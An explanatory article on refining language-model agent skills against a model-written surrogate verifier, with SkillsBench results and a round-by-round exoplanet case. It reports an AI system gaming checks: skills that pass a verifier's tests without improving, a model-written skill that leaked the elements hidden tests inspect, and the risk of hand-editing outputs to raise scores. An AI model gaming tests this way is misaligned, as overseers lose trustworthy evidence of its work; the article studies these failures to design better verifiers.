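# Refining agent skills against a co-evolving verifier, and the risk of overfitting to it

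## Agent skills and the tests that judge them

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts and reference documents, that a language-model agent reads before it works on a task. The agent is a language model inside software that lets it open files, run commands and read the results repeatedly until it hands in its work. A skill supplies the conventions, file formats and order of work that a specialist would know and a general model often lacks. People usually write skills by hand, which is slow, and since 2026 several research groups have used models to write them. One model writes and repairs the skill, a second model writes tests for the work that comes out of it, and the tests get harder as the skill improves. This process may lead to verifier overfitting, in which the skill gets better at passing the second model's tests without getting better at the task.

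### What a skill package contains

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), which describes a skill as a directory with one required file, SKILL.md. This file contains a name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The open standard's website, Agent Skills, lists three optional folders that can accompany it: `scripts` for code, `references` for documentation and `assets` for files such as templates. The whole directory is the skill package.

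Here is a small invented package for a water utility. It holds two files, of which the first is SKILL.md:

```
---
name: water-meter-report
description: Turn raw water-meter readings (CSV) into monthly
  consumption per meter. Use for usage or billing totals.
---
1. Readings are cumulative. Consumption is the difference between
   the last readings of two consecutive months.
2. The dial has five digits. After 99999 it starts again at 0, so
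   a falling reading means that the dial rolled over.
3. Run: python scripts/monthly_use.py readings.csv report.json
4. Check one meter by hand before you finish.
```

The second is the script, `scripts/monthly_use.py`:

```python
import csv, json, sys
from collections import defaultdict

last = defaultdict(dict)   # meter -> month -> last reading
for row in csv.DictReader(open(sys.argv[1])):   # rows in date order
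    last[row["meter"]][row["date"][:7]] = int(row["reading"])

report = {}
for meter, months in last.items():
    keys = sorted(months)
    report[meter] = {b: (months[b] - months[a]) % 100000
                     for a, b in zip(keys, keys[1:])}
json.dump(report, open(sys.argv[2], "w"))
```

Nothing in this skill is difficult, but without the first two rules an agent could easily report raw readings as consumption, or print a large negative number for the month when the dial rolls over. Most public skill packages contain even fewer files, but more text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 767,430 of them in *SkillsBench* and found that 59.9% contained only a SKILL.md file. The median SKILL.md was 4.8 kilobytes, several times the length of the one above.

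A tool, by contrast, is a single function that an agent can call, such as a web search or a database query. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* that a tool determines what an agent can do, but not when to do it, in what order, or how to judge the result. They model a skill as a root instruction document, a set of supporting resources, and the conditions under which the skill applies. In the water-meter package, the script alone could serve as a tool, and adding the description and the four rules makes it a skill.

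The other way to give a model know-how is training, which changes its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Nobody can open the weights and correct one wrong rule. A skill does not change the weights, so people can read it, edit it directly and attach it to a different agent without retraining anything, as Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce*. Training can still affect how well a model uses skills, though. Li and colleagues note that Anthropic trained its Claude models with awareness of the skill format, which may help those models use it.

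### How an agent loads a skill, and why two runs can differ

Skills load in stages to save space in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can attend to at once. When a session starts, the software gives the model only the name and description of each installed skill. If the model judges that a description fits the task, it opens the full SKILL.md, follows the instructions, and opens other files or runs scripts as needed. According to Anthropic, the agent can run a script without reading its code into context, so a skill can contain far more material than the window would hold.

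The agent has a choice at each stage, starting with whether to open the skill. Li and colleagues measured how often agents opened a suitable skill that was available in the task's folder. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex did so in 99.2% of attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in the open-source agent software OpenHands did so in 46.4%. Li and colleagues judge that finding the skill is usually not the bottleneck, because many failures come after the agent has read it.

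A run is one attempt by an agent to do the task with a given skill. Two runs with the same skill can end differently because the agent may take a different path through the task. Liu and colleagues note that two agents may interpret an instruction differently, call different tools, or recover differently from the same error. Making the model less random does not remove this variation. Li and colleagues set to zero the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters its choice of words, but still ran every combination three times because their set-up could not guarantee identical runs.

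A single pass is therefore weak evidence. If agents succeed with a skill in four runs out of ten, one check will pass it with probability 0.4. Three runs will all fail with probability 0.6³, or about 0.22, so in more than a fifth of cases a three-run trial could not tell this skill from a worthless one. A skill may also pass while it is being written and perform worse later, a shortfall that Liu and colleagues call the reproduction gap. They test each candidate with a fresh agent, which starts a new session in a clean environment and receives the package but none of the author's conversation or files.

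### What SkillsBench measures

Most published work on refining skills reports results on SkillsBench, which Li and colleagues first released in February 2026 and have revised since. The newest version has 87 tasks in eight domains, chosen from 400 that 142 contributors submitted. The tasks resemble professional work, such as building pivot tables from census data, finding flood-prone river stations, and repairing a security hole in a server. The contributors estimated that 53 of the tasks would take a specialist one to four hours and 28 would take longer.

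Each task has an instruction written by a person, a reference solution, a set of executable tests, and a container (an isolated, disposable computing environment) that holds the data. The agent sees the instruction and the data but not the reference solution or the tests, so the tests are called hidden tests. They check the files the agent leaves behind, compare numbers within set tolerances, and return the same verdict on the same files every time. No language model takes part in the judging.

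Most tasks also ship with curated skills, that is, skill packages that people wrote.

In the newest version all 87 do. A skill that contained the answer would make the benchmark pointless, so Li and colleagues require each skill to apply to a whole class of problems, and an automated check rejects packages with task-specific file names, constants or expected outputs. Skills can still help a lot under these rules. On the flood task, agents without a skill improvised with simple thresholds and passed 1.9% of the time. The curated skill names the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for flood frequency and gives the function calls that fit it, and it raised the pass rate to 68.5%.

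Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness (the software around the model) on every task, three times with the curated skills and three times without. With the skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. Those averages include partial credit on some tasks. If only full passes count, the rate rose nearly as much, from 31.3% to 47.7%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics and operations research (9.7). The curated skills lowered the pass rate on 13 tasks. Li and colleagues read through such failures and found skills that prescribed a heavy procedure where the agent already had a simpler one that worked.

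The 16.6-point gain comes from good skills on tasks where skills matter. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the benchmark's skills average 10.1 out of 12 on Li and colleagues' quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. The benchmark also had no control for length, so some of the gain could come from extra text of any kind. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) raises a related objection, that the evidence for skills comes almost entirely from agents that start fresh with a skill somebody picked for the task. In ordinary use, an agent has to choose from the skills its owner has installed.

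Li and colleagues then asked whether a model could write its own skills. In one session an agent received the task with the curated skills removed, plus Anthropic's guide to writing skills, and orders to write a package without solving the task. A second session then attempted the task with that package. The pass rates, in percent, came out below those for no skill at all:

| Harness and model | No skill | Skill the model wrote | Curated skill |
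|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Between three and eight of the 261 runs behind each middle figure are missing, which could shift it by about three points at most. The deficit had several causes. In the Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues audited, ten of twelve agents never looked at the package. In Claude Code, where both sessions shared one environment, writing the package sometimes used up effort that the task needed. Some packages were also wrong. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the model wrote that the coordinates were in millimetres and built in a thousandfold conversion, and both agents that used the skill submitted a mass off by three orders of magnitude. Li and colleagues later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well,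 so the test was partly at fault. The clearest success came from a leak, because the model had written the package inside the test environment and listed in it the page elements that the hidden tests inspect.

Part of the deficit, then, comes from the set-up, and a milder set-up gives less negative results. In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write a skill in one pass for each of the same 87 tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 35 tasks with its own skills and 39 without, Opus 4.8 solved 34 with and 32 without, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 30 with and 35 without. One-pass skills bring no reliable gain on this benchmark, but it is much less certain that they do harm.

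### Why refinement needs a checker

A skill written in one pass is a first draft. It can be improved by trying it and fixing what goes wrong, but finding out what went wrong is hard. The hidden tests could reveal a good deal, including the answers themselves. On a SkillsBench task about earthquakes, one agent's output passed seven of eight tests and failed the last because it gave a distance of 3,562 km where the test expected 3,878 km. A model given that message could write 3,878 into the skill and pass without understanding plate boundaries any better. Methods that refine skills therefore withhold such messages. In *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the model that revises the skill receives only a single pass or fail from the hidden tests.

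A pass/fail verdict gives little guidance for revising a skill. Tan and colleagues observe that a run may fail because an instruction was wrong or because the agent ignored a correct one. A wrong instruction needs correcting, while an ignored one may only need clearer wording, and the verdict does not show which problem occurred. Outside a benchmark there may be no verdict at all, since a company that wants a skill for its own billing data may have no test suite for it. Having the model reread its own work is not a reliable substitute. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who found that self-correction without outside evidence can reduce accuracy. The usual solution is a surrogate verifier, a separate model session that writes and runs its own tests in place of the hidden ones and explains the failures.

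This creates two measures of the same skill. True task success is the probability that a fresh agent with the skill produces work that passes the hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues write it as J(S) = E[R(y)], where S is the skill, y the files a run leaves behind, R the score from the hidden tests, and E the average over all possible runs. Repeated runs can only estimate this average. The checker score is the share of the checker's own tests that the output passes, or k/m for an output that passes k of m tests. The proxy gap is the checker score minus true success, with both on a common scale.

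The water-meter package can produce a wrong report that still passes a checker. Suppose a technician replaced one meter in March, when the old one stood at 40,210, and the new one reads 350 at the end of April. The script treats the drop as a rollover and reports consumption of 60,140 for a household that used a few hundred. A checker might test that the report exists, that every month has a whole number and that no number is negative. The report would score 3/3 but fail hidden tests that compare its totals with the correct ones.

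The checker in this example had no reference answer, so it could test only what it could infer from the instruction and the files. Its score can also differ from the true success rate by chance, because it scores the output of one run, while true success is an average over many. A checker that runs on the same model as the skill's author may make the same mistakes. If this checker had also read the scanned coordinates as millimetres, its tests would have accepted the wrong mass. Repeated revision tends to widen the gap between the score and true success, because each round keeps any change that raises the score, whether or not it improves the skill.

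### Where the method came from

Language models were used to test and select their own work before skill packages existed. CodeT (Chen and colleagues, 2022), as Liu and colleagues describe it, had a language model write both programs and tests, grouped the programs by which tests they passed, and used the agreement to choose among them. Voyager, which Wang and colleagues built in 2023 to play Minecraft, wrote small programs, checked for itself whether they worked, and stored the successful ones in a library. It collected 3.3 times as many distinct items as agents without such a library. Anthropic introduced Agent Skills on 16 October 2025 and published the format as an open standard on 18 December. By 20 December, OpenAI had added skills to the documentation of Codex (Willison, 2025). In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues combined model-written tests with skill packages in CoEvoSkills. Its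 verifier writes tests for the output of a whole skill package, and makes them harder whenever a skill passes them but then fails the hidden tests.

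## The refinement loop, step by step

In CoEvoSkills, one model session, the generator, writes a skill and uses it to do the task. The surrogate verifier then tests the files the generator produced. Once the files pass, a fresh agent repeats the task with the skill, and hidden tests check the result. If the result passes, the loop ends; if it fails, the verifier writes harder tests and the loop continues. Zhang and colleagues first posted the method as EvoSkills and have since changed the name and some of the prompts.

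### What each party sees

The parties work on the same task with different information:

| Party | Receives | Never receives |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Instruction, input files, background documents, a guide to writing skills, the verifier's diagnoses, the hidden tests' verdict | The content or error messages of the hidden tests |
| Surrogate verifier | Instruction, input files, the generator's output files, its own earlier tests | The skill, the generator's reasoning, the content of the hidden tests |
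| Fresh agent | Instruction, input files, the skill | The generator's conversation and working files |

The generator keeps one conversation for the whole run. The conversation starts with the task instruction and a copy of skill-creator, Anthropic's skill for writing skills. Each diagnosis from the verifier is then added to it, listing the failed test cases, the likely root cause and suggested changes. The generator also gets background documents on the subject, which Zhang and colleagues describe as general knowledge, with no worked solution to the task and nothing from the hidden tests. Their formal algorithm leaves these documents out of the starting conversation, so anyone who rebuilt the loop from the algorithm alone would give the generator less information than it had in the experiments.

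The paper prints the generator's prompt, which is essentially a seven-item checklist. The generator inspects the input files and documents, lists the installed software, writes or updates the skill, rereads the instruction to check that the skill covers all of it, runs the skill, fixes failures, and writes a summary for the next round. It must tick off every item in a progress file before declaring the task complete.

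Several rules in the prompt keep the skill consistent with its output files. The generator may not edit an output file directly, but has to change the skill and run it again. Otherwise it could correct a wrong number by hand and raise the score without fixing the skill. If the generator works around a bug during a run, it has to add the fix to the skill's scripts. The skill must also contain all the knowledge it needs, so that it still works for an agent without the background documents. The prompt also requires an approximate method for any problem with more than 1,000 combinations. This rule looks less sound, because a computer can often check a few thousand combinations exactly in under a second. Anyone who reuses the prompt should probably raise that limit.

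The paper does not print the verifier's prompt. Its formulas give the verifier the instruction, the output files and its previous test script. In the worked example, the verifier also analyses the raw data, so it must have the input files too. The barrier is meant to prevent confirmation bias, since a session that has read why the generator chose a method may well find the method reasonable. Zhang and colleagues call the verifier's tests "conditionally independent" of the generator's internal state, which is a fair description of what passes between the sessions. But both sessions run on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6 in one set of experiments and GPT-5.2 in the other, so the barrier does not rule out shared mistakes.

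The barrier may have been in a different place in an earlier version of the paper. The generator's prompt in that version included a warning that the verifier "derives expected values from the doc" and would reject any skill with different logic. Such a verifier must also have the background documents, so an error in a document would appear in both the skill and the tests, and the tests could not catch it. The newest prompt drops the warning and requires only that outputs follow the documentation and the task requirements exactly.

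When Zhang and colleagues evaluate finished skills, they add a hint to the instruction telling the fresh agent that specialised skills are available and that it should run the relevant one before starting. They report that without this hint, agents often failed to find the installed skills. The loop therefore improves a skill's contents, but gives much less evidence on whether an agent would open the skill unprompted.

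### The surrogate score and the two moves

The verifier's tests are assertions in code, for instance that a file exists or that a number lies in a certain range, and they give the same result every time on the same files. If y stands for the output files and V for a suite of m tests, e₁ to eₘ, the surrogate score is

R̃(y, V) = (1/m) × (1[e₁(y)] + 1[e₂(y)] + … + 1[eₘ(y)])

where 1[e(y)] equals 1 if the files pass test e and 0 if they fail it. Only a score of exactly 1 takes a skill on to the hidden tests.

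The loop alternates between two moves. In a repair, the tests stay fixed and the generator looks for a skill whose output scores higher:

next skill = arg max over S of R̃(Φ(S, E), V)

Here Φ(S, E) means the files that come out when an agent runs skill S in environment E. In an escalation the skill stays as it is and the verifier rewrites the tests. This happens only if the generator's files y pass every surrogate test while the fresh agent's files ŷ score below 1 on the hidden tests:

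next tests ~ verifier(instruction, y, V), if R̃(y, V) = 1 and R(ŷ) < 1

The sign ~ means that a model writes the new suite, so that chance plays a part in what it contains. With the formulas turned into ordinary words, the algorithm comes to about twenty lines:

```
skill = generator's first draft
tests = none yet
best, best_score = skill, 0
calls, repairs = 0, 0

while calls < 5 and repairs < 15:
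    files = generator runs the skill
    if files fail any surrogate test:
        diagnosis = verifier explains the failures
        skill = generator revises the skill
        repairs += 1          # the tests stay fixed
        continue
    fresh_files = fresh agent runs the skill
    score = hidden tests on fresh_files
    calls += 1
    if score == 1: return skill
    if score > best_score: best, best_score = skill, score
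    generator learns: "failed"
    tests = verifier writes a harder suite
return best
```

An invented run with the water-meter skill, which reported 60,140 units after a technician replaced a meter, illustrates both moves. Suppose the verifier begins with the three tests that this wrong report passed. A fresh agent then produces the same report, and the skill fails the hidden tests, which compare the totals with the correct ones. The generator is told only that the skill failed. The verifier re-examines the readings and the report, and adds a test that no month's consumption exceeds twenty times the meter's usual level.

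The score drops to 3/4, and the diagnosis identifies the meter and the month, with a replaced meter as the likely cause. The generator adds a rule that if a reading far below 99,999 is followed by a lower one, the meter was replaced and the new one started at 0. April's figure becomes 350, and the report passes 4/4 and then the hidden tests. If the verifier had added a different test, such as one that the months appear in order, the faulty report would have passed it, and the unchanged skill would have gone back to the hidden tests and used up another call.

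A repair is much weaker than the arg max in the formula, because the generator writes only one new version and the loop continues from it even if it scores lower than the version before. The tests do not change between repairs, so successive scores are measured on the same suite. But if a test is wrong, the generator has to satisfy it to move forward, because the algorithm lets the verifier rewrite tests only after a full pass.

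Escalation can also start when the tests are not too easy. The surrogate score comes from the generator's run and the hidden score from the fresh agent's run, and two runs with the same skill can end differently. A skill may yield correct files for the generator, which has the whole task history, and wrong ones for the fresh agent, which has only the package. The algorithm treats this as a sign that the tests were too easy. The verifier then has to write harder tests after seeing only the generator's correct files, not the ones that failed. Showing it the fresh agent's files would be a simple fix. It would leak nothing from the hidden tests beyond the failure itself, which the verifier can already infer from the request for a harder suite.

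An implementer also has to add a step where the verifier writes the first tests. The printed algorithm lacks one and begins with an empty test suite, so the first score would be 0/0. Counting that as a pass would send the unchecked first draft to the hidden tests and use one of the five calls. Counting it as a failure would be worse, because the suite stays fixed during repairs and the loop would revise the skill 15 times against no tests. In the paper's worked example, the first round already has 15 tests, so the verifier must have written a suite before the first score.

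### Limits, and which version comes back

A run that never passes stops after five hidden-test calls or 15 repairs, whichever comes first. Both limits apply to the whole run, so the repair count does not reset after an escalation. Each round counts as either a repair or a hidden-test call, so a run lasts at most 19 rounds, for example 14 repairs and five hidden-test calls, though most tasks need far fewer. Zhang and colleagues also limit each task to 3,000 seconds during refinement, five times the normal limit.

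The other limit is on the generator's conversation, which grows with each diagnosis. A guard against overflow takes effect when the conversation fills more than 70% of the model's context window. Under the prompt's instructions, if the context budget runs out, the generator stops updating the skill and writes notes on what still needs improving.

If a version passes all hidden tests, the loop returns it at once. Otherwise it returns the version with the highest hidden-test score. A later version replaces an earlier one only if it scores higher, so the earlier version is kept in a tie. If no version scores above 0, or if the repairs run out before any version reaches the hidden tests, the loop returns the first draft, even after 15 revisions.

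The last rule matters for anyone who copies the design. SkillsBench's final measure, as Zhang and colleagues use it, counts a task as 1 if all hidden tests pass and 0 otherwise. A loop that used this score to choose among versions would never record an improvement short of a full pass, so every unsuccessful run would end with the unrevised first draft. The algorithm instead scores each version by the share of hidden tests it passes. The software that runs the loop therefore uses more detailed information from the hidden tests than the generator is supposed to get.

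Zhang and colleagues' project page advertises the method as having "No GT supervision", where GT stands for ground truth, the hidden tests. The loop doesn't use the tests' content, but it does use their results to decide when to stop, when to escalate the verifier and which version to keep. A company with no test suite for its billing data could not run this algorithm as published. It could run the repair half, but would have to accept the first skill that satisfied the verifier.

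### An exoplanet, round by round

The paper traces one run in detail, on a SkillsBench task about a planet orbiting another star. The agent gets a record of the star's brightness, called a light curve, and has to find the planet's orbital period in days. The star dims slightly for a few hours each time the planet passes in front of it, and the time between two of these dips, called transits, is the orbital period. The agent first has to remove slow changes in brightness unrelated to the planet, a step called detrending.

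Two search methods matter in the run: box least squares (BLS) and transit least squares (TLS). BLS tries a grid of candidate periods and fits a box-shaped dip to each. TLS fits the rounded dip that a real planet produces because a star's disc looks darker towards its edge. TLS usually gives a more accurate period.

Zhang and colleagues number the skill versions separately from the rounds. Round 2 most likely ran version 2, and round 5 must have run version 4, the only one that uses TLS.

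| Round | Skill version | Surrogate tests | Hidden tests | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1: BLS | 0/15 | no call | Repair |
| 2 | 2: BLS, wider search | 15/15 | no call | Generator completes its checklist |
| 3 | 2: BLS, wider search | 15/15 | 3/4 | Escalation |
| 4 | 3: BLS, new detrending | 20/20 | 3/4 | Escalation |
| 5 | 4: TLS | 19/22 | no call | Repair |
| 6 | 4: TLS | 22/22 | 4/4 | Loop ends |

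In round 1 the skill failed every test. Its logic and output format had errors, and it searched for dips as short as 0.01 days (about a quarter of an hour), which let it mistake noise for transits. The generator raised the minimum dip duration to 0.05 days and the maximum from 0.2 to 0.3 days, and added a single function that ran the whole search.

The files from round 2 passed all 15 tests, but the generator had not yet ticked every item in its progress file, which the software required before running the hidden tests. The printed algorithm does not include this requirement, and a rebuilt loop without it would have first run the hidden tests one round earlier.

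The surrogate and hidden tests first disagreed in round 3, when all 15 surrogate tests passed but one of the four hidden tests failed. The verifier had computed its own period by running BLS on the raw light curve, and it accepted any answer within 1% of that period. For a period of about 3.24 days, 1% is 47 minutes either way. The hidden test required the period in days to be correct to five decimal places, and the fifth decimal place is less than a second. The generator's period was close enough to the true one to pass the verifier's check, but the BLS grid was too coarse to get five decimals right. According to Zhang and colleagues, the verifier could not have inferred the required precision without seeing the hidden test code.

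The verifier went from 15 tests to 20, while the generator replaced its detrending method with a median filter, which handles outliers better, and cut the longest dip to 0.15 days. In round 4 the new version passed all 20 surrogate tests but again only 3/4 of the hidden ones, so the five added tests had missed the problem.

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of what was wrong in this round. Its table of rounds has the note "Precision fixed, alias check fails" (an alias is a false period, such as half or double the true one). But according to the description of version 3, the precision problem persisted because the BLS grid was still too coarse. The main lesson Zhang and colleagues draw from the case is that BLS seems unable to reach five decimals on this task. That conclusion fails if version 3 had already fixed the precision, because version 3 used BLS.

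In version 4, the generator switched to TLS and to Savitzky–Golay detrending, which preserves the shape of the dips better. The new version searched periods from 0.5 to 15 days, then searched again within 2% of the best candidate. It also compared the result with the results at half and double that period to rule out aliases.

This better skill scored lower in round 5. The verifier had grown to 22 tests, some of which compared the answer with its own BLS result. BLS gave 3.24158 days and the generator's TLS gave 3.24156, a difference of 1.7 seconds. The verifier counted this as a failure, although the generator's answer was the more accurate of the two. The old 1% tolerance would have allowed a difference about 1,600 times larger. The verifier had evidently made its comparison far stricter, as the hidden tests seemed to require, but it still used the less accurate method as its reference.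 A test isn't useful if its tolerance is smaller than the error in its reference value. A verifier could estimate that error, for example by repeating its BLS search on a finer grid, and set the tolerance no tighter than the change it finds.

Three of the 22 tests failed in that round, and the paper describes only this one. Its table of rounds presents round 5 as the verifier catching a regression, and the discussion says such catches save hidden-test calls. The discrepancy over the period suggests that the verifier delayed the run instead. If it had accepted the TLS answer and the other two failures were equally harmless, the skill would have gone straight to the hidden tests and the run would probably have ended a round earlier.

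By round 6 all 22 surrogate tests passed, and so did all four hidden tests. It is unclear how, because the list of versions has no fifth version and the algorithm does not let the verifier change a failing suite. Either the verifier relaxed its comparison anyway, or a small unrecorded change in the skill altered the output. If the verifier had not corrected its error, the generator would have kept revising a correct skill until the repairs ran out, and the loop would then have returned version 2, since version 3 only tied with it at 3/4.

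SkillsBench supplies five curated, human-written skills for the task, with 1,096 lines of documentation and no executable code. The final refined skill is much shorter, with 64 lines of instructions and 142 lines of Python in nine functions. The curated skills present BLS, TLS and a third method as equal alternatives, while the refined one prescribes TLS and explains why. It also removes only data points more than three standard deviations from the average, because a threshold of two deletes some of the transits.

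Fresh agents with this skill passed the task in all five attempts. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a skill that works 55% of the time would pass all five about one time in twenty. An earlier version of the paper compared the five passes with rates of 53.5% for the curated skills and about 34% for skill-creator. Those rates are averages for the whole benchmark, since five attempts at one task can only give multiples of 20%. The newest version drops the comparison.

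### One bit or 75%

According to the generator's prompt, the algorithm and the project page, the generator learns only whether the skill passed or failed the hidden tests. Because a pass ends the loop, it is only told when the skill fails. After round 4 of the exoplanet run, it would have known only that two versions had satisfied the verifier and then failed the hidden tests.

In the case study, however, Zhang and colleagues write that the generator gave up BLS after "two rounds of 75%" feedback, and that without this feedback it would have kept adjusting BLS forever. With four hidden tests, a score of 75% is much more informative than a failure, because it means that three tests pass and one does not, so the output is nearly right. If the score stays the same after a change in detrending, the change probably did not help with the failing test. A generator that sees the share of tests passed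 can use the hidden tests to guide its changes, which a pass/fail verdict is meant to prevent.

The case study's wording may just be loose. The software records the share of tests passed to choose the best version, so someone writing up the run from its log would see 75% where the generator saw only a failure. Two plain failures could also have led the generator to try another method. But the case study appeared in an earlier version of the paper, whose generator prompt mentioned only "host verifier feedback" and did not limit it to pass or fail. The newest prompt explicitly describes an opaque verdict, yet the 75% remains in the case study. The documented design therefore gives the generator only one bit, pass or fail, but the exoplanet run is poor evidence that the experiments followed it. The code that adds feedback to the generator's conversation after a failed hidden-test call would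 settle the question, and anyone who reuses the code should check that line first.

The exoplanet run also departs from the algorithm in what prompts a revision. In the algorithm, a hidden-test failure changes the surrogate tests, and the generator revises the skill only after a surrogate test fails. In the run, versions 3 and 4 each came directly after a hidden-test failure, with no failed surrogate test in between, so the generator was responding to the hidden verdict itself, as the newest prompt permits. The verifier helped with the errors of round 1, but its escalated tests passed an imprecise answer in round 4, and the one failure described from round 5 was false. The switch to TLS, which solved the task, came in response to the hidden tests.

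## Building a verifier that cannot see the real tests

In the exoplanet run, the surrogate verifier first accepted a period that was too imprecise and later rejected one that was accurate. Both mistakes came from its expected values, the answers it compares with the skill's output. The hidden tests contain the right values, but the verifier isn't allowed to read them, so it has to derive its own from the instruction, the input files, its own knowledge or an outside source. How well it does this depends largely on when it writes its tests, how long it keeps them and which model it runs on.

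### Before or after the output

In CoEvoSkills, the verifier sees the output files from the generator's first run before it writes its first tests. In reSolve, the method of Liu and colleagues, the verifier also receives the skill package that produced the files. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) excludes the output, at least in its formula, where the tests depend on the instruction, the task's environment and facts retrieved from the web.

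Reading the output first shows the verifier the file names and date format, so it won't fail a correct report for writing "2026-04" where the test expected "April 2026". It can also check odd values closely. The danger is that the verifier may treat the output as the standard. Suppose the verifier in the water-meter example opens the faulty report, sees 60,140 units for April, and then has to set an upper limit for one month. It might choose 99,999, the most a five-digit dial can show, and the report would pass. If it had set the limit before opening the report, it would have had to base it on normal household use, and a limit of a few thousand would have exposed the error.

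*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment that measured this effect in software tests. Tests that models generated from faulty code inherited its faults, and the share of faults they detected fell from 25% to about 14%. The effect may be weaker in CoEvoSkills, because output files reveal less about the author's method than code does. In reSolve, the verifier reads the package, including its scripts, which is closer to the experiment.

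In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eistv (2026) gave five models a written requirement but no source code, and asked them for the part of a test that decides whether a result is correct. On ten real bugs from a Java library, the models' answers agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program under test. Ma and Eistv call this a pilot, and ten bugs are too few to show much more than that the approach can work.

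Tests written from the requirement also inherit any error in it. *Verification Trap* (2026) added a false statement to programming tasks, that the input list was already sorted, and measured the share of the verifier's tests that used unsorted lists. That share fell on both benchmarks and for models of every size tested. A skill loop has the same weakness because both sessions read the same instruction.

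Facts from outside the task can help, because neither session made them up. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, studied code that models repair after a software update. One update made Python's `sum()` function more accurate, so its results stopped matching totals already stored in a ledger. Such a mismatch doesn't cause a crash, and ordinary checks tend to pass. The study used 73 tasks based on documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite. In its main part, each repair was a choice from a fixed menu of code fragments, so Chen and colleagues could run every possible repair. A check on typical inputs let through 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input per task, written from the release note, reduced that to 6.5%.

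The benefit was more uneven when models wrote whole programs. The extra input cut the share of wrong programs that passed the checks from 51.7% to 11.4% for the small open model gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model that produced few wrong programs. All these checks also had a source of correct answers that skill verifiers usually lack. Running the old program on the old software gave every expected output, so the release note was needed only for ideas about what to try.

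A verifier could combine the two orders by writing its expected values to a file before it opens the output, then reading the output only to learn names and formats. None of the three skill methods works exactly this way.

### One suite or a new one each time

The CoEvoSkills verifier keeps its test suite fixed during skill repairs, so scores stay comparable, but wrong tests remain in use. The OpenSkill verifier can correct its own mistakes because it revises its suite each round. It starts with its previous test script and the list of failures, repairs any broken tests, and then adds deeper ones, up to a limit of 60. This makes scores harder to compare across rounds, since a drop from 18/20 to 18/24 may only mean that the verifier added four tests that the skill had never passed.

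In reSolve, the verifier writes a new test suite for every candidate skill. The search starts with four skills that the model wrote independently, and a fresh agent tries each. If one passes all the hidden tests, the search ends. Otherwise, the two with the highest surrogate scores each get two revisions. This step happens up to twice, so there are at most 4 + 2 × 2 × 2 = 12 candidates. The surrogate score decides only which candidates survive, and a parent can survive alongside its revisions.

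Twelve suites cover more of the requirements than one, because each verifier session checks different things. But their scores aren't directly comparable. If a parent passes 8 of 10 easy checks and its revision passes 6 of 8 hard ones, the search ranks the parent higher, at 0.80 against 0.75, even if the revision is the better skill. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this. They call the score a ranking heuristic and don't claim that it estimates the hidden reward.

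Even so, the ranking seems to help. On 86 SkillsBench tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the full method averaged 74.9% over three runs per task. Without the surrogate score for choosing survivors, it averaged 66.0%, a loss of 8.9 points (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3). This was the smallest loss from removing any of the three components Liu and colleagues tested. Replacing the parallel candidates with a single chain of revisions lowered the average by 15.5 points. The intervals account only for variation from the choice of tasks. Each setting had only one search, so some of the difference could be luck.

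The software could make the scores comparable by saving every candidate's output and running every suite on each one. The checks are ordinary code, so this would need no further calls to a model. Checks that depend on one candidate's file layout would have to be excluded, but the rest would score every skill on the same scale.

### One model in both roles

Zhang et al. and Yan et al. both run the generator and the verifier on the same model in separate sessions. This hides the generator's reasoning from the verifier but doesn't remove mistakes that the model makes in every session. In the newest version of CoEvoSkills, the verifier also receives the generator's background documents, along with any errors in them.

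Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) refers to Knight and Leveson's work on correlated failure, in which two programs built on the same reading of a specification fail on the same inputs. The paper argues that a second agent reduces the correlation only if it does not pick up the first agent's interpretation by reading its code, reasoning or tests. Two sessions of the same model also share training data, and the paper leaves open whether separate contexts are enough.

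*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gives some idea of how often an agent's code and tests share a mistake in finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures deform under load. Among failed submissions that the agents had tested themselves, 71 (28.5%) had code and reference calculations that relied on the same unvalidated assumption or error. In one, the model Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading in its solver and its expected results. The solver passed the model's own tests but failed four of the five benchmark checks. A verifier in a separate session would probably catch some of the 71, though perhaps not a misreading like Kimi K3's.

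Chen and colleagues found less reason for concern. They paired each of four models as test writer with each as repairer on 21 tasks. Pairs that used the same model for both roles did no worse than mixed pairs, and tests from GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest model in the group, worked best whichever model wrote the repair. They report the comparison as descriptive because they made it after seeing the results and used one prompt. It also doesn't test the main danger, that a mistaken belief shared by the test writer and the repairer gets into the tests, because the models chose only the inputs and the old program supplied the right answers. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* is the better guide when a verifier has to supply those answers too.

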